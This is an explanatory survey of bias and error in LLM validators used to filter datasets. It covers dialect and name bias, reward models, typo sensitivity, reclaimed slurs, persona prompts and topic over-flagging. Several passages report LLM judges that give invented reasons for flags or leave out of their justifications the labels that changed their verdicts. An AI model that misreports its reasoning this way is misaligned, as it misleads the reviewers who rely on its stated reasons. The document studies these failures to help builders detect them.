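A reviewer who receives a flag without a reason has to check the item against all the criteria. If the flag comes with a reason such as "page 12 contradicts this figure", the reviewer will probably look for that problem and may not look for others. Reviewers also tend to defer to a model's suggestions, and a precise page number gives the impression that the checking has already been done. If the item is defective but the stated reason is false, a careful reviewer may disprove the reason, treat the flag as a false alarm and return a bad item to the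 dataset.

Invented details are easy to overlook. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), models answering questions about research papers cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of an article with four tables. When ten experts assessed answers without guidance, no more than three mentioned any one type of hallucination, and one noticed a false citation only because the expert's own name was wrong in it. Five found invented citation details when they had a list of error types to look for.

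An invented reason can also ruin a correct item without any human involvement. In one case from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model rejected the correct answer to a geometry problem, 17, by misapplying a real theorem about circles. The model that had written the answer then changed it to 7. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how often this happens. *LEMON* (2026), which offers a little more evidence on frequency, used an LLM to mark statements that a source did not support. In a sample, the LLM mostly erred by marking too many statements, and clear misses were rare.

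When people review only the flagged items, invented reasons for passing an item do less harm because nobody reads them. They matter when a dataset builder samples the passed items to estimate how many defects the validator missed. A reviewer who sees "correct, page 7" beside each item may overlook some defects, which would make the estimate too low.

### Reasons that leave out what changed the verdict

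Reasons can also mislead by omission. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM judges preferred answers labelled as from 2025 to those labelled as from 1950, and answers labelled as human to those labelled as an LLM's. None of their justifications mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found almost no acknowledgement of such labels in further tests. A builder who looks for bias in a validator's reasons will therefore miss much of it. Changing the label and comparing the verdicts is a better test.

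Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that misleading labels can change a model's explanation even when they do not change its verdict. They asked five small open models to compare pairs of summaries with the same content, and attached misleading labels about which one an LLM had written. When the labels did not change the verdict, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations still echoed them. For three of the other models, the figure was 10% or less.

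### Making reasons easier to check

Requiring judges to quote evidence before giving a verdict seems to help. Tapwal and colleagues first showed the judges the wrong labels and then the right ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries had not changed. When they had to quote the relevant passages and then score the summaries using only those notes, they changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases. Asking them to reason through a list of criteria without quoting anything made little difference. The models were small and the study gives no confidence intervals, so anyone building a validator would need to test the method on it.

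Software can check whether a quotation occurs in the source. This check would have exposed the random text in the scoping-review spreadsheet, but not the genuine passages under the wrong heading. A bad argument can also contain a real quotation. For *GRACE* (2026), a dataset about Canadian law, the builders therefore added a second model, which had to work through the statute on its own before reading an answer's conclusion. It also had to name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. Having to name a defect makes a low score easier to check, but may also encourage the model to invent one.

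Asking a second model whether a reason is correct is a weak safeguard. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges assessed explanations of why a system had denied a request, and rated 84% to 89% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Given one faithful and one unfaithful explanation, they would have rated the faithful one higher only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, one judge reached 97% when asked a narrower question, whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. A dataset builder could similarly ask whether an item would meet the criteria if only the defect named by the validator were corrected.

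A model's reasons may still help reviewers decide which items to check first. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that the wording of a model's explanations helped predict whether its labels of classroom dialogue were correct, even if the explanations did not reflect how the model had chosen those labels. The researchers expect this signal to weaken as models write more polished explanations.

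## Experiments that change only names, dialect or spelling

A validator may flag one group's text more often simply because that text contains more defects. Matched pairs rule this out because the two texts differ only in name, dialect or spelling. If one is sound, the other should be too, so a validator that regularly flags only one group's version is reacting to that difference. A single pair proves little because a model's verdicts also vary by chance, so researchers run many pairs and check whether the model flags one group's version more often.

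The method comes from sociolinguists, who used the matched guise technique of playing recordings in two languages or dialects and asking listeners what the speakers were like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave the models tweets in African American English and Standard American English, and measured which adjectives each model linked to the writers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the five adjectives linked most strongly to African American English were all negative. When the researchers named the race instead, the top five were all positive. A builder therefore can't rule out this kind of bias by asking a validator to describe a group.

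The method depends on how closely the paired texts match. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a fuller version of the same study, lists some of the pairs. In one, "I'm finna go to sleep" became "I am finally going to sleep", although "finna" means "about to". The human translators also tidied some punctuation and spelling, so some pairs differ in more than dialect.

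### Names and dialect in 19 models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and more than 4 million judgements, nearly all from its experiment on names. For that experiment, Törnberg wrote 211 short, deliberately uninformative self-introductions, mentioning things such as enjoying quiet moments at home, and inserted first names typical of Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. Törnberg measured the gap as the share of "yes" answers for the minority name minus the share for a White name of the same gender.

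Most of the gaps were a few hundredths or less. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the average gap was 0.012, or 12 extra "yes" answers per 1,000, and it was statistically significant for only one model. Of the 2,964 gaps across all combinations of model, question and group, 116 (4%) were significant after correction for the number of tests. One of the larger gaps was on self-discipline, where Black names lowered the rate of "yes" answers by 0.060 on average, and the gap was significant for seven models.

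The agreement among 18 of the 19 models is better evidence of bias than any single model's result, but it is weaker than 18 independent results would be, because eight of the models came from OpenAI and all 19 read the same texts and names. The names also signal more than race. The Black list includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older woman, and the Arab list includes Rajesh and Alain.

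For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in Standard American and African American English. The African American English versions used up to nine documented features of the dialect, such as "be" for habitual actions, "ain't", double negatives and omitted "is". The gaps between the two versions were far larger than the gaps in the other experiment. The table compares the average gaps on four questions that appeared in both experiments.

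| Question | Black name instead of White name | African American instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |

All 19 models showed significant dialect gaps in how often they judged the tone professional and the speaker educated. The gap for professional tone ranged from −0.145 to −0.988 across models. Llama 4 Maverick called the tone professional in 94% of its answers about the standard introductions and in none about the dialect versions. On the messages, 18 of the 19 models rated the dialect version toxic more often (average gap +0.091), and all 19 rated it angry more often (+0.153). Researchers had earlier found a similar tendency in hate speech classifiers.

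Törnberg argues that African American English follows its own rules and that nothing in its grammar justifies the penalty. The models' judgments of what is "professional" could be defended on the grounds that the word describes a social convention and that many American employers would give the same answer. Whichever view is right, a builder who asks for a professional tone is asking the validator to apply that convention. The defence is much weaker for toxicity and anger, since the two versions of each message make the same complaint.

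The size of the dialect gaps is less certain than their direction. The models gave 144,402 answers in this experiment, but these covered only 35 pairs of texts, all written by applying a list of dialect features. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* reports that texts with many dialect features evoked stereotypes more than twice as strongly as texts with few. Real writing with only an occasional "ain't" may therefore produce smaller gaps. Törnberg also showed the models ten texts at a time, usually a mix of both dialects, which may have led them to compare the texts.

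Törnberg ran the models between January and March 2026. Providers have since replaced many of them, so the figures may not hold for current models. Names can still affect newer models, though. In Wang and Song's October 2026 experiment, all three models often inferred gender from a name despite instructions not to.

### Why hireability went the other way

Names affected hireability in the opposite direction from dialect. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with White names. The gap averaged +0.076 and was significant for 12 models. All 19 also rated people with Black names higher than people with White names, by 0.031 on average, but the gap was not significant for any single model. The gap for Asian names was similar, and there was no consistent gap for Hispanic names. By contrast, in studies that sent employers matched job applications, applicants with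 minority names got fewer replies.

Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected. Discrimination by name in hiring is well known and easy to test, so the training that teaches models to follow instructions may have targeted it. Dialect bias is harder for an auditor to notice, and that training may not have addressed it. Törnberg didn't compare models before and after this training, so the explanation is untested. It does fit Hofmann and colleagues' finding that training on human feedback improved what models said about Black people without improving the models' associations with the dialect.

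A builder who tests a validator only by swapping names in job applications could conclude that it is fair, or even that it favours minorities. The same validator might still reject most text in African American English because of its tone.

### How a "professional, well-written" criterion works in practice

Suppose two customers of the same restaurant write these reviews, both labeled positive:

- "The servers are usually busy on Fridays, but they are never rude."
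- "The servers be busy on Fridays, but they ain't never rude."

Both reviews are about a restaurant, make sense, contain no abuse and carry the right label. A validator that applied only those criteria should pass both. If the builder adds "the review must be professional and well written", the validator will probably pass the first and flag the second. It may give "grammatical errors" as the reason, although using "be" for habitual actions and using double negatives follow the dialect's grammar.

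At Törnberg's average gap of 0.774, a model would reject about 77 more of 100 sound reviews in African American English than of the same reviews in Standard American English. The 0.091 gap for toxicity would add about nine rejections, and the 0.009 gap in professional tone for Black names would add about one. These figures are rough illustrations, because the models judged introductions and messages, and their answers did not decide whether a text stayed in a dataset.

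The easiest remedy is to remove style from the criteria unless the dataset needs a particular style. A dataset builder who wants readable reviews can ask the model whether a reader could tell what the customer thought of the restaurant. Name masking, which worked well in Wang and Song's experiment, has no good equivalent for dialect. Software could rewrite each review in standard English before validation, but even human translators can change the meaning, as the "finna" example shows.

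### Reward models and African American English

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train other models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then used published rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American English, changing the grammar before the spelling. They counted a reward model as correct if it gave the better answer the higher score.

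All 17 models were less accurate on the converted texts. Most had started with accuracies between 71% and 89%. The average loss was four percentage points, and the loss was significant for 12 models. One model preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt left out "is". This loss of accuracy is a different kind of harm from a penalty for dialect. If both answers are in African American English, a uniform penalty would lower both scores and leave the order unchanged, so a drop in accuracy means the model is worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

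Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models scored one dialect higher than the other when the content was the same. On the converted texts, all 17 models scored standard English higher, with moderate to large effects. But on 2,365 pairs that included real tweets and transcribed speech, nine models scored the African American English version significantly higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

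The conflict between these results has two plausible explanations. The real texts came without prompts, which reward models normally expect, so their scores may be less meaningful. The converted texts may also have sounded odd. Students who spoke the dialect rated other texts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the apparent preference for standard English could therefore be a preference for natural text. Mire and colleagues call for human-written pairs that include prompts, which would help to separate these preferences.

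### Dialect or unfamiliar spelling?

The same doubt applies to every dialect experiment. A judge might penalise "feelin" or "cus" because it treats them as typing errors, as it would for any careless writer. The writer's review would disappear from the dataset either way, but the remedy would differ. If typing errors were the whole problem, correcting the spelling or switching to a model that handles errors better would solve it.

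Spelling errors can distort verdicts. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with 3,822 model-written answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina. Judges decided whether each answer favoured the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then added typos or informal spellings, or removed punctuation, and asked the judges again.

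| Judge | Verdicts changed by typos | From "neither" to one person | From one person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

These figures are for typos in roughly three words out of ten. The typos made the two weaker judges much more likely to see bias in an answer they had called neutral, especially for questions about religion and disability. A dataset builder who used Llama 3.1 8B to remove stereotyped text would therefore probably lose some harmless text because it contained typos. GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts under each kind of noise, with no significant lean in either direction. Ryu and colleagues measured whether verdicts changed, but did not check whether the original verdicts were right or whether the new ones matched the stereotype.

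The objection is therefore reasonable for small or old judges and weaker for strong ones. Even the smallest gap in professional tone among Törnberg's 19 models was 14.5 percentage points, well above the 2% of verdicts that changed for GPT-5.4, but the tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive. Ryu and colleagues also did not change grammar, partly because they did not want to treat the grammar of a stigmatised dialect as noise. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about features such as the use of "be" for habitual actions.

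*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* compared dialect with noise by testing GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 on standard English tweets with random changes to letters and words. The noisy tweets evoked negative stereotypes about half as strongly as African American English did (0.048 against 0.097 on the study's scale), even though they were much harder for the models to predict. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the noisy tweets should have evoked the stereotypes more strongly. An invented error, "he am going", had no significant effect, while the use of "be" for habitual actions had the strongest effect of the eight dialect features tested.

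Half is still a substantial share, so noise may explain part of the dialect effect in those models. How much it explains is uncertain because some random changes produce features of the dialect, for instance by deleting "is" or the last letter of "going".

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models. They paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven German dialects with standard German translations that a native speaker had checked. They gave the models one passage of each kind and asked which writer better fitted adjectives such as "disorganized" or "educated". They then replaced the dialect passages with standard German in which they had altered about half the words. The bias was stronger against the dialects than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness, and the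 differences were significant for most models.

The effect of model size also counts against the noise explanation. In Ryu and colleagues' experiment, newer and larger judges tended to handle noise better. If dialect bias came from the same weakness, it should shrink in those models too. But Bui and colleagues found that larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones in the same family. Among the older American models, the larger ones also tended to understand African American English better yet show stronger negative associations with it. Using a stronger validator may therefore reduce errors caused by typos without reducing dialect bias.

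### Other dialects and low-resource languages

Törnberg's names came from voter records in six Southern US states, and the dialect is also American, so those results don't show how a validator treats names and dialects elsewhere. The German study is evidence that the problem extends beyond the US. When Bui and colleagues asked for decisions, such as which writer should apply for farm work and which for psychiatry, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice about education more than 95% of the time. The models had to assign one option to each writer, which can turn a slight preference into a nearly uniform result. A validator that assesses each item separately might show a much smaller gap.

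Naming the dialect usually made the decisions more biased, whereas naming the race in the American study produced more positive associations. Adding a note such as "the author writes in Bavarian dialect" to a validator's prompt, so that it doesn't mistake dialect for errors, could therefore make it more biased. It would be wise to compare flag rates with and without the note first.

In low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from, a validator may also fail to understand the item. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven judge models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 other languages. The judges did best in European languages and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama 3.3 70B and a small Qwen model were close to guessing. Accuracy varied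 less between languages in mathematics and engineering than in subjects such as psychology and business, where the answer depends more on social context.

When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer. Unfamiliarity explained only part of this. For one judge that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the preference for English over Chinese remained even when the two answers were equally predictable to the judge. Builders of multilingual datasets should therefore avoid asking a validator to choose between items in different languages.

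The direction of the error is harder to predict for low-resource languages than for dialects. Zhou and colleagues cite four studies in which judges scored text in these languages lower, which would produce false flags. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores where human raters disagreed, which would cause a validator to miss defects. This happened especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

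Few researchers check which way their judge errs. The same survey reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or gold labels in at least one language, but some chose the language where a check was least needed. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human judgments only in English. Eight reported no check, and three of those judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. Ten of the 33 relied entirely on GPT models, so any weakness those models share would affect all their verdicts.

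The survey recommends testing the judge on a representative sample in each target language and recording who the human raters are, including how well they know the language. People who don't know a dialect may also misjudge text written in it. For a Yoruba dataset, this means paying Yoruba speakers to check some of the items the validator passed as well as those it flagged, which offsets part of the money saved by using the validator.

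## Studies of hate speech labels and of whose judgement they match

Dialect bias in hate speech labels is older than LLM validators. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews research from 2019 which found that widely used toxicity datasets linked African American English with offence, and that models trained on them labelled tweets in the dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect called fewer of these tweets offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

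Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether LLM labels also pass this bias on. They had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English into classes such as "hate" or "abuse" more often than tweets in Standard American English. They also had a higher false-flag rate for African American English. The measured gap could be an underestimate, because if the human reference labels also overstated offence in African American English, some of the classifiers' false flags would have counted as correct.

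Naming the dialect in the prompt made the problem worse, as it usually did in the German dialect experiment. Even more of the African American English tweets were labelled hateful or abusive. The same information had made human annotators more lenient, so guidance written for people may not have the same effect on a model.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a word that outsiders have used to insult a group and that some of its members now use with pride or affection. Readers often can't tell from the text alone whether a post containing one is harmful, because that depends on who wrote it.

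Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built the QueerReclaimLex dataset for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and kept those that used a slur in a possibly harmless way but that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled these with eight terms ranging from "queer" to words that are still taboo.

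Six gender-queer annotators, two per post, judged whether each post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group that the word refers to (the in-group), and if the author did not. The researchers dropped 88 posts that one annotator called harmful and the other harmless. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from an in-group author and 82.4% from an outsider.

Dorn and colleagues then tested two toxicity classifiers and three LLMs. The LLMs first received only the post and a definition of harm. In another version, the prompt also stated whether the author was in the group and gave four worked examples with explanations.

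| Model and prompt | In-group author: flag precision | In-group author: detection rate | Outside author: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, post only | 18% | 97% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 31% | 90% | 53% |
| Llama 2, post only | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Llama 2, author and examples | 40% | 78% | 81% |
| Mistral, post only | 24% | 65% | 32% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 32% | 28% | 49% |

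When the models were given only the post, at least three quarters of each model's flags were false if the author was in the group, and the models missed 36% to 68% of the harmful posts if the author was an outsider. Information about the author and worked examples helped Llama 2 most. Stating only the author's group did less for in-group posts, where 18% of Llama 2's flags were correct, about the same as with no information.

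Dorn and colleagues report that the models scored worst on the 464 posts that made the author's membership clear, for instance by saying "us". Flag precision on these posts was 19% at best. Low precision was hard to avoid because only about 15 of the posts were harmful, judging by the published detection rates. The false-flag rate is more informative. Calculations from the published figures suggest that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly 60% of the harmless posts when it saw only the text, and Llama 2 flagged about 45%. With author information and examples, Llama 2's rate fell to about 15%, but it missed four of the 15 harmful posts instead of two.

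These rates would probably be lower on a random sample of posts by the same people, since Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that had already misled one classifier. Validators and human reviewers of other datasets also need information about who wrote a post, but many dataset builders remove usernames and profiles to protect privacy.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested later models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and four systems built for moderation. They used 300 posts rather than QueerReclaimLex. Each post contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by members of the targeted communities. No system agreed reliably with the community labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

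Part of the disagreement may arise because the annotators had to assume that the author was in the group, while the models' basic prompt gave only the task definition. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't establish how the strongest current models handle reclaimed slurs.

### Moderation systems that disagree with each other

Moderation systems can disagree about even a plainly positive sentence when they have no information about its author. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most combined one of 125 groups with a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to act. The rest were positive or neutral, and some of the positive ones used a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people".

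Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave positive sentences with anti-Black slurs hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes treat such sentences as implicit hate speech, so by their standard OpenAI's service missed hate speech. The annotators of QueerReclaimLex would probably have wanted to know who was speaking before judging the sentences. When a builder writes "no hate speech" in a prompt, the validator model determines whether such sentences count.

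For positive sentences without slurs, most systems gave average scores below 0.02. Mistral's moderation service and Google's Perspective API averaged about 0.1, partly because the group named affected their scores. For example, the Mistral service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99.

The systems also reacted more strongly to hateful sentences about some groups than others. Across all seven, the average score was 0.82 when the target was a sexual orientation, 0.79 for race, 0.58 for class and 0.56 for level of education. Hostility towards poor or less educated people may therefore be more likely to go unflagged. However, the scores aren't flag rates. Mistral's service appeared to flag sentences from a score of about 0.63 and OpenAI's from about 0.40, so the same score can produce different verdicts. The sentences were also formulaic, and the systems date from 2024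 or early 2025.

### When members of the same community disagree

Members of a targeted community may disagree about what the label should be, so asking them may not settle it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the labels that Chance and Chang later used. Twenty-one LGBTQIA+, Black and women annotators labelled posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed, with 100 posts for each slur. They answered questions such as whether the use was derogatory, whom it targeted and whether they would report it as hate speech.

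The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. Assuming the author's group barely improved agreement. On whether to report a post, alpha was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed that the author did not.

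QueerReclaimLex's annotators agreed far more, scoring 0.76 on a similar measure (Cohen's kappa). They had a detailed definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues wanted personal views and gave their annotators no training. Some of their annotators' disagreement could therefore come from reading the questions differently. But in interviews, these annotators also connected their judgements to their own experience with the words, which a clearer definition would not change. They came from professional networks in AI, so a broader sample might disagree even more.

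Disagreement among annotators affects the error rates in the four-cell table. If five annotators split three to two, a validator whose label matches the minority's is counted as wrong, but it would be counted as right if one person in the majority changed their mind. A builder can keep the individual votes and report error rates separately for posts on which annotators largely agreed. For the other posts, the builder has to either specify in the dataset's criteria whose view counts or publish the split instead of a single label.

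Human disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' errors. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) compared LLM and human hate speech labels using a measure that allows for differences of opinion, and the models still diverged from people. But Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found that LLMs matched the combined human labels better than individual annotators did on three of five datasets, though combined labels can hide a minority's view.

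### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

Some researchers try to recover that view by giving the model a demographic profile, such as "a Black woman", and asking it to judge as that person would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open-weight models. They had the models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were on five-point scales, then compared the answers with 43,402 ratings by 971 people of known gender, age, race and education.

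The researchers compared whole distributions of ratings because two groups can have the same average even when their ratings differ. In one example, four men all chose the second or third point on the offensiveness scale. Of four women, two chose the first point, one the third and one the fifth. Both groups had the same average. The researchers measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of steps that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The similarity score is 1 minus this distance divided by 4, the largest distance possible on a five-point scale. In the example, the distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.75.

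Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Among models tuned to follow instructions, similarity was on average 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. Similarity was almost the same for men and women.

Demographic profiles had little effect on the instruction-tuned models on average, but they moved the models closer to White annotators and men and further from Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The harm was greatest when models rated offensiveness, the task closest to hate speech labelling. Asking a model to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator lowered its similarity to actual Black annotators by 0.074, and the profile of a Black woman lowered it by 0.087.

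The models seem to have exaggerated how easily these groups take offence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated text 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but giving the models a Black profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but a female profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. A validator with such a profile would therefore probably flag more text without matching the group's judgement any better.

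Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than smaller ones. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, moved closer to every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that this training causes the uneven effect. Their data averaged only six ratings per text, so a group's distribution for any one text could depend on one or two people, though the main patterns held when they checked for this. They tested only English and no closed models. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, also found that the biases of models given personas differed significantly from those of human annotators. A profile is a poor substitute for recruiting members of the group whose judgement a builder needs, and the choice of reviewers matters for the same reason.

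### Over-flagging that the overall score does not reveal

A validator can also judge one subject much more harshly than people do without this showing in its overall score. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. An LLM selected 25,974 comments about immigration from a set of about 278,000. Crowd workers judged whether each of 5,000 of these was hostile to immigrants.

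GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the same comments. In the main prompt, the researchers asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. In a separate prompt, they asked GPT-5.2 for the label directly, and they also ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of comments labelled hostile in five of the 22 topics.

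| Topic (comments labelled by people) | People | GPT-5.2, two questions | GPT-5.2, one question | Qwen, two questions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border control (51) | 33% | 82% | 78% | 88% |
| Welfare and economic competition (293) | 33% | 34% | 62% | 49% |
| Angela Merkel's party and the events of 2015 (218) | 18% | 39% | 44% | 43% |
| Islam (38) | 66% | 63% | 87% | 92% |
| Rejection rhetoric (22) | 4% | 4% | 36% | 41% |

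Border control was the only topic that every set-up over-flagged heavily, exceeding the human rate by 45 to 63 percentage points. With two questions, GPT-5.2 over-flagged mostly on that topic, although it also exceeded the human rate by more than ten points on five others. The other set-ups over-flagged more widely. The one-question prompt seems to have led GPT-5.2 to label any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile to immigrants.

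GPT-5.2 with two questions caught all 17 hostile comments about border control but also flagged 25 of the 34 harmless ones (counts inferred from the published percentages). Automatically discarding the flagged comments would therefore have removed most of the harmless discussion of the subject. Hakimi and colleagues found that leaving border control out of the test changed the overall score of classifiers trained on LLM labels by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the topic supplied only about 11 of the test comments. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels for the whole pool did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four comparisons. GPT-5.2's labels cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels.

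Hakimi and colleagues attribute the border-control flags to negative wording about borders, often aimed at politicians rather than immigrants. The instructions may also have contributed. The two-question guidelines given to both people and models list demands for stricter borders as one sign of a negative portrayal, and the models may have applied that line more literally than the crowd workers.

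The human labels also have limits, as only one worker labelled most of the comments. The sample deliberately included extra comments that the one-question prompt had marked hostile, which probably widens the gaps. In a check of 120 comments, an expert agreed with the majority of workers on 96% of the comments where the workers were unanimous and 72% of those where they split.

### Harmless speech flagged and hostility passed

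On Islam, GPT-5.2's two-question labels agreed with people's on only half of the comments. Comparing flag rates alone would have made the labels look accurate, since the model marked 63% of the comments hostile and people marked 66%. The figures imply that the model missed 10 of the 25 comments people marked hostile and flagged 9 of the 13 they considered harmless, so the errors almost cancelled out in the total. Switching from one question to two had brought the model's flag rate close to people's on this topic but lowered agreement from 68% to 50%.

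Veiled hostility is difficult to label because the same words can be read in opposite ways. One TikTok comment said that "we" take people as they are, then added a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, a term for a dominant national culture to which immigrants are expected to adapt. The writer could have been mocking either tolerance or the demand to adapt. Classifiers trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen labels all chose the reading that the crowd majority had rejected, with at least 88% confidence. A dataset builder who sends only low-confidence predictions to reviewers would miss an error like this.

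Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems flag harmless speech and miss hostility for the same reason: they judge the wording instead of what the writer is doing. They flag a familiar slur even when its use is friendly, and can miss a polite message asking a child to keep a secret from a parent because it contains no suspicious word. The researchers tested five open systems in 11 languages, and 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language were worse than native speakers at separating harmful from harmless cases. One system had its highest rates of both errors in the same language. The researchers also propose that systems which recognise behaviour would treat languages more equally, but they have not yet tested this. Two of the three work for a company, Tuteliq.

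Their results suggest that checking only for false flags is not enough. A validator that understands little of a language may flag almost nothing in it, which looks fair to its speakers but leaves abuse against them in the dataset. Making a validator less sensitive to reduce false flags on a dialect will also let through more abuse written in that dialect. Builders can test for both errors with contrasting pairs from HateCheck, a published test suite. One pair contrasts the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights" with the abusive "That's only natural for a queer like you", and a validator that reacts only to the word "queer" will get one of them wrong.

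## What automatic filters remove from real datasets

When items flagged by a validator are deleted automatically, false flags leave gaps in the dataset. Nobody reads the deleted items, so a builder may never learn that many came from one group or dealt with one subject. Published deletion rules give some idea of what is missing from generated data. For web text, researchers have compared collections with and without a filter and counted what it removed.

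### Two rules for deleting generated items

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple made training data for a guardrail, a model that screens chatbot requests for harmful content. LLMs generated a million requests, half labelled safe and half unsafe. Several LLM judges then classified each request and stated their confidence. The team deleted a request if the majority verdict contradicted its label and the confidence exceeded a threshold. They also deleted any request labelled unsafe that the judges did not identify as unsafe, whatever their confidence. The paper does not report how many requests these rules removed.

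Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, required more agreement. Their benchmark contains about 51,000 generated requests and replies in 13 language settings, based on AI regulations from different jurisdictions. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) judged whether each item broke a stated rule. The team kept an item only if at least four of the five gave the same verdict, which became its label.

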